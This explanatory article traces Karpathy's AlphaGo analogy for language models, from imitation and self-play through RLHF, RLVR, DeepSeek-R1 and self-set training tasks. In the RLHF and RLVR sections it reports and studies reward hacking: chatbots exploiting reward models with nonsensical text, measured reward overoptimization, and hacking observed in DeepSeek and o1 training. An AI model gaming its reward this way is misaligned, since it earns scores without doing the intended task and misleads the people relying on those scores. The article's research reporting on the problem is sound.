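# Imitation, then self-play: Karpathy's AlphaGo comparison and the future of language models

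## How AlphaGo learned to play Go, 2016 to 2023

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, has argued since 2023 that the Go program AlphaGo became superhuman in two steps, first by imitating human games and then by learning from its own wins and losses. In his view, language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had completed only the first step, and whether they could take the second depended on finding a reward as clear as winning. AlphaGo's actual history is more complicated than two steps, and some of the complications affect the comparison.

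Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A game lasts about 150 moves with about 250 legal choices at each, which makes some 10^360 possible sequences. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching ahead and scoring positions with a handcrafted formula. Nobody managed to write a good enough formula for Go. DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, set out to build a program that could learn one.

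A program that plays Go needs a policy, a rule that gives each legal move in a position a probability. Imitation learning produces a policy by adjusting the program until it gives high probability to the moves people made in recorded positions. This doesn't train the program to win, so it learns strong players' habitual mistakes along with their good moves. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. AlphaGo's reward was +1 for a won game, −1 for a lost one and zero for every move before the end. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponent is a copy or an earlier version of the learner.

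### The 2016 system

DeepMind began with imitation. As Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe it, they trained a 13-layer neural network on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. Each update moved the network's weights σ in the direction

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂σ

where s is the position and a is the move the human played. On positions kept out of training, the network's favourite move matched the expert's 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. That gap mattered more than it looks, since small gains in accuracy produced large gains in playing strength. The team also trained a much cruder policy that matched only 24.2% of expert moves but needed two microseconds per move instead of three milliseconds.

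For the self-play stage they copied the imitation network's weights into a new network and set it to play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. (Always facing the newest version risked overfitting to that one opponent.) The update rule became

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

with ρ for the new network's weights and z for the result of the game, +1 or −1. Apart from z this is the imitation formula. But a is now the network's own move, and the update makes it more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. Every move in a won game gets the same credit, bad ones included, and only over a great many games do the good moves pull ahead. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, puts the number at over a million.

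The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85% against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the network looked no moves ahead at all. A forerunner of AlphaGo, which four of the same researchers had trained by imitation alone, had managed 11%. (Dean credits the 11% to AlphaGo's own imitation network, which seems to be a slip.)

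DeepMind next trained the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When trained on human games, the network memorised their results, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. At 150 moves a game, 30 million positions come from only about 200,000 games. DeepMind therefore had the self-play network play 30 million new games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

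In a match, AlphaGo chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs had used for years. Starting from the current position, each simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + k · P / (1 + N)

Q is the average score of the positions the search has reached through that move. The second term is a bonus for exploration, where P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of earlier visits to it, and k sets the size of the bonus. The search therefore begins with moves the policy network favours and shifts towards moves that score well. When it reaches a new position, it averages the value network's score with the result of playing the game out to the end using the crude, fast policy. Once the search is over, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. In October 2015 this system beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil,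 the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap.

### Lee Sedol and Move 37

In March 2016 an improved AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. The 37th move of the second game became the most famous of the match. Almost all the commentators agreed that no human would play it, and DeepMind's engineers estimated the chance of a human doing so at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. "Move 37" has since become shorthand for a discovery that no human would have made.

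Dean explains that the estimate came from the imitation network, so a program trained only on step one, imitation, would almost never have played the move. The same network supplied P in the search formula, so the move presumably started with almost no bonus, and the search must have chosen it because the positions that followed scored well.

AlphaGo's search took its move suggestions from the imitation network. Silver and colleagues found in 2016 that the search played better with these than with suggestions from the self-play network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. They guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Self-play games did, however, give better training data for the value network, which AlphaGo used to judge positions.

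The two-step summary also leaves out search, which let the program look ahead at every move. Without it, the 2016 networks played at about the level of the best earlier programs, which were strong amateurs. Imitation and self-play produced a superhuman player only after DeepMind added search. For the match with Lee, DeepMind also used search in training, so that the value network learned from fast games played by the whole program instead of games played by the policy network alone.

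### AlphaGo Zero

The following year DeepMind removed step one altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and used no human games. It had a single network with two outputs, move probabilities p and an estimate v of the result. For each move of a self-play game the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations, and the visit counts gave a second set of probabilities, π, usually much stronger than p. Training then minimised

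l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls v towards the actual result z, the second pulls p towards π, and the third keeps the weights θ small. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better target. This loop still involves something like imitation, but the network copies its own search, whereas AlphaGo's first network copied people.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it played that version under the time controls of the Lee match and won 100–0. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of Google's AI chips, and the older version ran on 48.

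To test how much the human games had helped, DeepMind trained an identical network to predict the KGS players' moves. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, used Zero's algorithm but started from human data. A larger Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. That result doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because Master also kept some handcrafted inputs and the old playouts. Still, none of these results shows a clear lasting benefit from human games. They gave a head start that a day or so of computing could replace, a point that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would later use to criticize language models.

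Search was much harder to do without. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The network alone was slightly weaker than the complete 2015 program that beat Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144.

### Why Go suits self-play

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it was given the rules. Self-play works in Go mostly because those rules are fixed and completely known, so a computer can simulate any line of play without error, as often as its computing budget allows. Both the training and the search rely on this.

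The result of a game is also certain, because a short program can count the final board. DeepMind used the Tromp-Taylor rules for self-play because a computer can apply them to any position, whereas human scoring conventions are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders.

Self-play also provides a well-matched opponent. A learner that always wins or always loses gets little information from the result, and playing a copy of itself keeps the games close at every level of skill. Even in the first game, when both sides play at random, one of them wins, and without that result to learn from, AlphaGo Zero could not have started from random play.

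Other properties of Go look less essential. MuZero, a 2020 successor from DeepMind, learned to plan without being given the rules. Self-play can also work when players can't see everything. In Stratego, players hide the identity of their pieces, yet a program called Ataraxos learned the game from 163 million games of self-play and beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15–1 with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). Both programs still had large amounts of practice and clear outcomes.

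### The attacks on KataGo

A program that learns by playing copies of itself faces opponents that share its blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such blind spots in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. They froze a copy of it and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat that copy. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but on the board it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

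Their first adversary exploited the scoring by leaving stray stones inside territory that any human would have awarded to KataGo. When KataGo passed, the stray stones kept that territory from counting under Tromp-Taylor rules. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Because the result could be dismissed as a technicality, the team hard-coded a rule against early passing and trained again.

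The second adversary is harder to dismiss. It steers the game so that KataGo builds a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture. The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting the team judged much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

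People can also use the trick. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an enormous advantage. In more ordinary play, by contrast, people in the game had thought even one win would be a success for Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. Shin received a two-stone handicap and KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report of the match.

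Idealised versions of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's real training evidently had not. From December 2022, its developers tried to fix the weakness directly by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a later network, even when that network searched only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired KataGo, it used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

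Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others, with the defender searching 65,536 positions per move. A new ring attack won 56% of games against a May 2024 KataGo, which had received much more of the same repair work. The team also ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train, and the last attacker still won 42% of games. Finally, to test whether KataGo's architecture was the cause, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. It lost 78% of games to a ring attack. Having largely ruled out the architecture, they named self-play itself as a likely cause, since a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may never explore such positions.

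Each repaired program did hold up well against the attacks it had trained on, and new attacks took more computing to find. One new adversary beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 positions per move but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the remaining weakness. The obstacle is the computing needed to collect them. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them.

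## Karpathy applies AlphaGo's two steps to language models, 2023 to 2024

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its developers first train it on a huge collection of documents, adjusting its weights to minimise

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where x_t is the token that actually came next. AlphaGo's imitation network learned in the same way, with board positions in place of the preceding text and human moves in place of tokens. For Llama 2 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, this stage took about 10 terabytes of internet text, 6,000 GPUs, 12 days and $2 million, according to *Notes on "Intro to Large Language Models"*, a viewer's write-up of a Karpathy talk. The result is a base model, which can only continue documents. If a user types a question, it may well continue with more questions.

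To turn the model into an assistant, companies in 2023 hired people to write questions and ideal answers, perhaps 100,000 pairs, and ran the same training on this smaller set. Karpathy counted both stages as imitation, since in each the model learns to reproduce what people wrote. The second stage only gives it better writing to learn from.

Many developers then added reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From these choices the developers train a reward model, a neural network r that gives any answer a score, by minimising

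−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the answer people preferred, y₂ the one they rejected, and σ a function that turns the difference in scores into a probability. The language model then writes new answers, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model becomes very different from its original version.

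In May 2023, Karpathy gave a talk at a Microsoft conference, *State of GPT*, in which he showed a chart of this process with four stages. He labelled the last one "Reinforcement Learning", so by his account chatbots already had a reinforcement learning stage. In 2024, he first explained in full why he didn't count that stage as AlphaGo's step two.

### The missing reward, November 2023

Karpathy's *Intro to Large Language Models* (2023), an hour-long video for a general audience, includes a chapter called "Self-improvement, LLM AlphaGo". He had first given the talk at a security conference, where nobody recorded it, so he recorded a version himself and posted it on 23 November. He was working at OpenAI at the time.

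Karpathy explained that imitation had made AlphaGo no better than the players it copied, and that it surpassed them only through self-play, where a win was easy to detect. Language models had taken only the first step, imitation. The obstacle to the second was that language has no general reward that can quickly and automatically tell a good answer from a bad one. He thought models might be able to improve themselves in narrow domains, where such a reward might exist.

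Two details of the talk don't quite match AlphaGo's history. Karpathy treated search as a separate topic, under slow, deliberate thinking. He hoped models would one day explore a tree of possibilities and use extra time to become more accurate. In AlphaGo, search and learning were much harder to separate, and the program became superhuman only with both. Karpathy also seems to have taken a number from a different program. *Intro to Large Language Models* (2024), a written summary of the video, says AlphaGo passed the best humans in 40 days, but that was the training time of the larger AlphaGo Zero, which skipped step one.

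Others had connected AlphaGo with language models before Karpathy did. In June 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *Wired* that Gemini, the company's next language model, would combine "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the abilities of large language models. His co-founder Shane Legg went further on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that October, arguing that real creativity requires searching through possibilities. He gave the example of Move 37, an unlikely move that AlphaGo identified and found by search to be good. Legg emphasized search, whereas Karpathy emphasized practice with a reward. Karpathy's contribution was the simple two-step scheme, in which language models had completed only the first step.

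### Practising for itself, March 2024

Karpathy left OpenAI in February 2024 and spoke the next month at AI Ascent, an event run by the venture capital firm Sequoia. An audience member asked whether next-word prediction could ever lead to a model that generates new ideas in physics, a sort of artificial von Neumann. According to the transcript, *Making AI accessible with Andrej Karpathy and Stephanie Zhan*, he replied that "we've done step one of AlphaGo" and that nobody had yet done the reinforcement learning, the part that "made something superhuman".

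He then gave a reason for step two that had been less prominent in November. When a person writes out the ideal solution to a mathematical problem for a model to imitate, they spell out what people find hard and skip what people find easy, but different things are easy and hard for the model. Some steps are trivial for it, and others are too large for it to follow. Everything after a step it can't follow is poor training material, because it depends on that step. A model that is bad at four-digit addition should learn to use a calculator for it, and it can learn this only by trying problems and finding out what works for it. Karpathy compared this to textbook exercises, which make a student use the material instead of just reading it.

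This argument would apply even if every human solution in the training set were perfect, because a perfect solution for a person can still be the wrong one for a model to learn from. There is some support for this in Go. When DeepMind compared AlphaGo Zero with an identical network trained on human games, the self-taught program was worse at predicting human moves but better at winning. Karpathy still called human examples a good starting point for the practice that should follow.

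### "RLHF is just barely RL", August 2024

At the Sequoia event, Karpathy also said in passing that RLHF was so weak it hardly counted as reinforcement learning. He argued this fully in August in a post on X, *RLHF is just barely RL*, where he asked what would have happened if DeepMind had trained AlphaGo the way companies trained chatbots.

In this imaginary project, DeepMind shows people two Go boards at a time and asks which they like better. It collects perhaps 100,000 comparisons and trains a reward model to match the average judgement. It then trains AlphaGo to play moves that lead to boards the reward model scores highly, without ever checking who won.

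Karpathy finds two faults with this. First, people's impressions of a board, which he calls a "vibe check", can be wrong, so even a perfect copy of them would reward some losing positions. The second fault, which he considers much worse, is that the reward model is a neural network trained on only a tiny share of possible boards. On unfamiliar boards, it will sometimes give a very high score to a terrible position by chance, and reinforcement learning finds these positions quickly because it searches for high scores.

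He reports the same behaviour in language models. After too much RLHF, a chatbot may answer many prompts with something like "The the the the the the", and the reward model gives this a very high score. Developers can add the example to the reward model's training set with a low score, but the next run produces another nonsensical answer that scores highly. In practice they stop after a few hundred or a few thousand updates, whereas DeepMind could keep training AlphaGo for as long as it had the computers.

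Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgement is too expensive to consult thousands of times, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for it, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising. The stand-in's score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, roughly following

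R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point and α and β depend on the reward model. Bigger reward models delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. This is good evidence for Karpathy's second fault. It can't test the first, since the experiment treats the stand-in as correct by definition.

Karpathy overstates the contrast when he calls the reward in Go "impossible to game". The first program that attacked KataGo did something close to gaming it by winning on a scoring technicality. The reward in Go is far harder to exploit than a reward model, but it still depends on a formal rule matching what people mean by winning.

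The post also explains why RLHF helps at all. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, but they can pick a decent one from several. Comparisons therefore let a model learn from people's ability to judge poems, which is better than their ability to write them. RLHF can also discourage a model from making things up, if the reward model is good enough to detect it.

Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the reinforcement learning work behind ChatGPT, had made a stronger version of that last point in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. He argued that when a model imitates an answer containing facts it doesn't know, it learns to state things without knowing them. It should answer or admit ignorance depending on what it knows, which the person writing the example can't see. Reinforcement learning can teach it when to do each because it works on the model's own answers.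 Karpathy's argument about human solutions to mathematical problems is very similar, but Schulman used his in favour of RLHF. This suggests that RLHF already offered practice, one of the benefits Karpathy wanted from step two, but lacked a reward good enough to make long practice worthwhile.

*Planning in LLMs*, a forum post from around the time of the November talk, had also placed RLHF closer to AlphaGo than Karpathy did. It compares the reward model to AlphaGo's value network, because each estimates how good an answer or a position is, and it treats a human ranking of several answers as a very simple kind of search. The comparison describes the parts fairly, but the value network learned from the results of finished games, while a reward model learns from opinions. The title of Karpathy's post therefore holds up well as a claim about the reward, though it is unfair as a claim about method,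 since RLHF does use a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Karpathy ended with the problem of finding a better reward. He asked how anyone could objectively score a summary of an article, a joke, or an answer to a vague question about installing software. His fourth example, rewriting Java code in Python, looks easier to score because a computer can run both programs and compare their outputs. He wrote that no one had convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. A model trained that way, he thought, would have "a real shot of beating humans in open-domain problem solving".

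### The argument as premises

Karpathy never set his case out formally, but the three statements together amount to this:

1. A model that only imitates people ends up at about their level.
2. Reinforcement learning can take a model past that level.
3. It can do so only with a reward that remains reliable when a model optimises hard against it.
4. Language offers such a reward in some domains and lacks one in most.

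Language models should therefore become superhuman first in domains with a reliable reward, and elsewhere only if someone invents one. AlphaGo supports the claim that reinforcement learning can go beyond imitation, though in 2024 the evidence came mostly from games. Experience with RLHF supports the claim that a reliable reward is necessary. The premise about imitation is false if taken strictly, although it sounds the most obvious.

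Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested it in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained networks of the kind used in language models on chess games from the website Lichess, keeping only games by players below a certain rating. The networks learned only to predict the next move. Those trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500, better than any player they had imitated.

The trick was in how the networks chose their moves. A model's temperature T controls how much chance enters the choice, by changing its probabilities p to

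p_T(a) ∝ p(a)^(1/T)

At T = 1, the model picks each move about as often as people did, including mistakes. As T approaches zero, it always picks the most likely move. Suppose 60% of players would find the best move in some position and the other 40% would make different mistakes. The low-temperature model would always find the best move there, because it in effect takes a vote among all the players it learned from, which cancels out mistakes they don't share.

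The same mechanism fails when a mistake is more common than the best move. If only 10% of players find the best move and half make the same mistake, the model makes that mistake every time. Zhang and colleagues found that a network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which they attributed to less variety in those games. A vote could not have produced Move 37 either, because AlphaGo's imitation network gave the move almost no chance, and a lower temperature would have made it even rarer.

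So a model trained by imitation can outperform every individual in its data, and "about their level" has to mean something like the level of the group's consensus. That level could be high for a language model trained on the writing of millions of people, especially on questions where many people know the answer and each makes occasional mistakes. But imitation doesn't give the model a way to find what nearly everyone has missed. Karpathy's argument needs only this weaker claim, so the chess result narrows his first premise without weakening his conclusion much.

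### Where the improvement comes from

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes widely on AI, raised a different challenge in a comment on *Planning in LLMs*. Gwern proposed asking of any scheme for self-improvement, "where does improvement come from?" A model can improve only by using computing power to work out more of what is already implicit in it, or by getting new data.

In Go, computing power also produces data, because a program that simulates more games collects new, perfectly accurate data about the only thing it needs to learn. Language mostly describes a world that a computer can't simulate this way, and a model gets no new information about that world from conversations with itself.

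The post had suggested that one language model might train another from scratch by grading its output. Gwern expected the student to find some very specific gibberish that the teacher scored highly, and to learn almost nothing else. This is the second fault Karpathy described, with a language model as the judge. Training a model on its own best answers works somewhat better, since the model can learn to reach quickly a conclusion that used to take it many steps. Another commenter pointed out that the gains are limited but need not be small. As long as a model recognises good answers more easily than it writes them, it can learn from its own judgement, and it might learn to notice and correct its own errors. Gwern agreed that the gains were real but said they had so far run out after two or three rounds, because a model trained to write only its better answers soon can't tell which of them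 are better.

Both sides agreed that language models, unlike AlphaGo Zero, needed step one. Even random play in Go produces a winner to learn from, but a language model with random weights produces strings of unrelated tokens, and a judge has little reason to prefer one string to another.

Gwern did think a scheme could work. A model might build a large tree of arguments about a question, identify the uncertain premise that most affects the conclusion, and ask a person about that premise. It would then retrain on the corrected tree and start another. The improvement would come partly from computing and partly from a small amount of well-chosen human knowledge. A reliable reward has to carry information that the model doesn't already have, and someone or something has to supply that information. Karpathy's version leaves this condition implicit.

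### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The comparison had by then entered AI forecasting. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models could do the work of an AI researcher. He based this mainly on projecting the fairly steady growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency a few years forward, along with gains from turning chatbots into agents.

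The extrapolation had a weak point, which he called the data wall. Meta had trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a widely used archive of the web held only about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. If models kept needing more text and it ran out, extra computing power would improve them much less.

Aschenbrenner answered with the example of AlphaGo, describing the same two steps as Karpathy. He called finding an equivalent of the second step for language models a key research problem for getting past the data wall, and expected it to be the key to surpassing human intelligence. Like Karpathy in March, he compared existing training to skimming a textbook. He wanted models to work through hard chapters as students do, attempting the problems and learning from their mistakes.

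Karpathy saw step two as a way to exceed the quality of human text, and Aschenbrenner also saw it as a way to make up for the limited quantity. The second goal is in some ways easier, since practice could add to the supply of training material without ever producing a superhuman answer. But a model that can generate unlimited text still needs some way to tell which of it is worth learning from. Aschenbrenner suggested synthetic data, self-play and reinforcement learning, but largely left open what would replace winning as the measure of success. He expected the leading laboratories to solve the problem, partly because they were betting so heavily on it. Still, he said the data wall made his forecast more uncertain in both directions, because progress might stall or a successful method might bring larger gains than the trend lines implied.

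## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers arrives, late 2024 to mid-2025

On 12 September 2024, a month after Karpathy's post on RLHF, OpenAI released o1, a plausible candidate for step two. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes o1 as a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and that was trained with reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem. Thinking time therefore served part of the purpose that search had served in AlphaGo.

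OpenAI didn't say what the reward was, but people who rated the answers preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, though not in some ordinary writing tasks. One would expect this pattern if the reward came mostly from problems with checkable answers. Karpathy, in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, later called o1 the first demonstration of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. An automatic check can compute such rewards, for example by comparing an answer with the known one or by running a program against tests. The investment firm Sequoia Capital, on its podcast page *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, presented o1 as the most general combination so far of language models and AlphaGo-style training.

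### DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, and explained how it had trained the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also describes R1-Zero, a simpler experiment that is more useful for the comparison with AlphaGo. The team applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first showing it any worked solutions. It told the model to reason and then answer, but not how to reason. A program checked the model's final answers to mathematics problems and ran its code against tests. The model also earned a reward for using the required format.

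The team avoided reward models for this training because they had seen language models exploit them in long runs, which was Karpathy's main objection to RLHF. With automatic checks, they could train R1-Zero for 10,400 updates. Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 problems, so the run used about 5.3 million answers in total.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 began at 15.6%. The first preprint reported a final score of 71.0%, and the revised paper gives 77.9%. The difference may be due to a jump included in the revised account at update 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%.

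R1-Zero started from a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code, whereas AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, started from scratch. DeepSeek removed only the second part of step one, in which a model copies worked solutions.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make DeepSeek-R1 more usable, the team first trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. An early version trained on these examples scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and further training raised it to 79.8% in the finished model. Examples that suited human readers were evidently not the best for teaching the model to solve problems, as Karpathy had suggested in March 2024.

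### The training rule

For each problem q, the model writes a group of answers o₁, o₂ and so on, and the check gives each a reward r, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then receives a weight

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Leaving out some safeguards, the update to the model's parameters θ is

Δθ ∝ Σ A_i · ∂ log p(o_i | q) / ∂θ

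DeepMind used this rule for AlphaGo's self-play network, with the game result z in place of the weight A. The safeguards limit how much one update can change the model's probabilities and penalise the model for drifting far from a reference copy.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. Every token gets the weight of its whole answer, so a right answer that contains a pointless detour also makes the detour more likely. Only many repetitions can separate the useful steps from the rest, as with the bad moves in games AlphaGo won.

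A correct answer gets more weight when fewer of the eight are right. If only one is right, its weight is +2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Step one matters because a model with random weights would almost never produce a right answer, so almost every group would be useless. Even if a model solved a problem once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a right answer. DeepSeek similarly explains that the base model had seen enough mathematics and code to propose plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

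### Karpathy's reading of the results

Karpathy responded to R1 in a post on X in late January 2025. He divided learning into two kinds, imitation and trial and error, and gave AlphaGo as his favourite simple example of both. He thought nearly all the surprising results in deep learning came from trial and error. Alongside the examples from games, he now cited the way R1 went back over its assumptions and tried a different approach. As in March 2024, he argued that a model could never learn this by imitating people.

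Partway through one solution, DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started checking its work. During training, its use of the word "wait" had risen suddenly and its answers had grown much longer, though DeepSeek had not directly rewarded either change.

Reinforcement learning may not have invented the habit of reconsidering answers. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in the base model's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some reasoning from them. Several other research groups found that some base models reconsidered their answers before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have made a rare behaviour common because it helped, which is useful but a smaller achievement than Karpathy described.

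In February he expanded on the comparison in *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a video of more than three hours. He described reinforcement learning as "guess and check" and showed a graph in which a Go program trained by imitation levelled off below Lee Sedol's strength, while one trained by reinforcement learning passed it. The graph seems to come from the AlphaGo Zero paper. If so, it compares two separate programs and doesn't show reinforcement learning building on imitation.

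Karpathy hoped that language models might eventually find their own Move 37 in open-ended problem solving. It might be an analogy no person would think of, or a way of thinking in a language other than English. There was already faint evidence for the last possibility, since R1's performance fell slightly when DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language. But DeepSeek attributed the language mixing to a base model trained mostly on Chinese and English. Karpathy thought any such discovery would require a very large and varied set of practice problems, which the leading laboratories were trying to build.

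He was more cautious about tasks whose results can't be checked automatically, such as writing a joke about pelicans. With 1,000 updates, 1,000 prompts per update and 1,000 jokes per prompt, people would have to judge a billion jokes. A reward model can replace the human judges, but only for a short training run, as he had argued in August 2024. DeepSeek similarly used rewards based on human preferences for only the last 400 of 1,700 updates in R1's final stage, because longer training led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

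Karpathy said that training could continue indefinitely where answers are checkable. That was too confident, because a check can also have loopholes, and OpenAI had already reported some reward hacking in its tests of o1.

### Practice without an opponent

RLVR rewards success, as AlphaGo's second step did, but it doesn't use self-play. R1-Zero had no opponent, and people supplied its problems. DeepSeek's figures imply that there were roughly 200,000 problems and that the model went through them about 1.6 times.

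A fixed set of problems becomes easier as a model improves, unlike a self-play opponent, which improves along with the model. Eventually the model gets many of the problems right on every attempt and learns nothing from them, so someone has to find harder ones.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to give that job to the model itself. In their system, one model both sets and solves small coding tasks. To set a task, the model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples. Running the code checks the answer, so nobody has to supply an answer key.

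The model earns a reward for setting a task as well as for solving one. If s is the share of its own attempts at the task that succeed, the reward for setting it is

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A task the model solves once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, one it solves seven times in eight earns 0.125, and an impossible one earns nothing. Favoring hard but solvable tasks serves much the same purpose as a well-matched opponent in Go. Training began with a single program that returned its input unchanged, although the model had already learned to read and write code from human examples.

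The method raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on problems written by people scored 48.6. The mathematics score improved most, from 23.9 to 39.1, even though the method trained the model only on code. Larger models gained more.

That is a good result, but it doesn't show that human problems had become unnecessary. One model trained on human mathematics problems scored 45.8 in mathematics. When Zhao and colleagues switched to a model from Meta's Llama family, their method raised its average score by 3.2 points, while training on human problems raised it by 4.5.

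Two later projects suggest that running the code was essential. In *R-Zero* (August 2025), Chengsong Huang and colleagues had one copy of a model set mathematics problems for another, and used the solver's most common answer as the answer key. Scores rose at first, but the share of correct answers in the key fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds as the problems became harder. Gwern had expected something similar of models that learn from their own judgement. *Self-play SWE-RL* (December 2025) is probably the strongest follow-up. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had a model insert bugs into real software projects and then repair them, using tests as the check. The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, and beat a version trained on issues written by people.

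### Whether the training adds ability

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Absolute Zero*, published a more sceptical result. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* examined whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

They measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt, it is

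pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of success in one attempt (k = 1) has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (k = 256).

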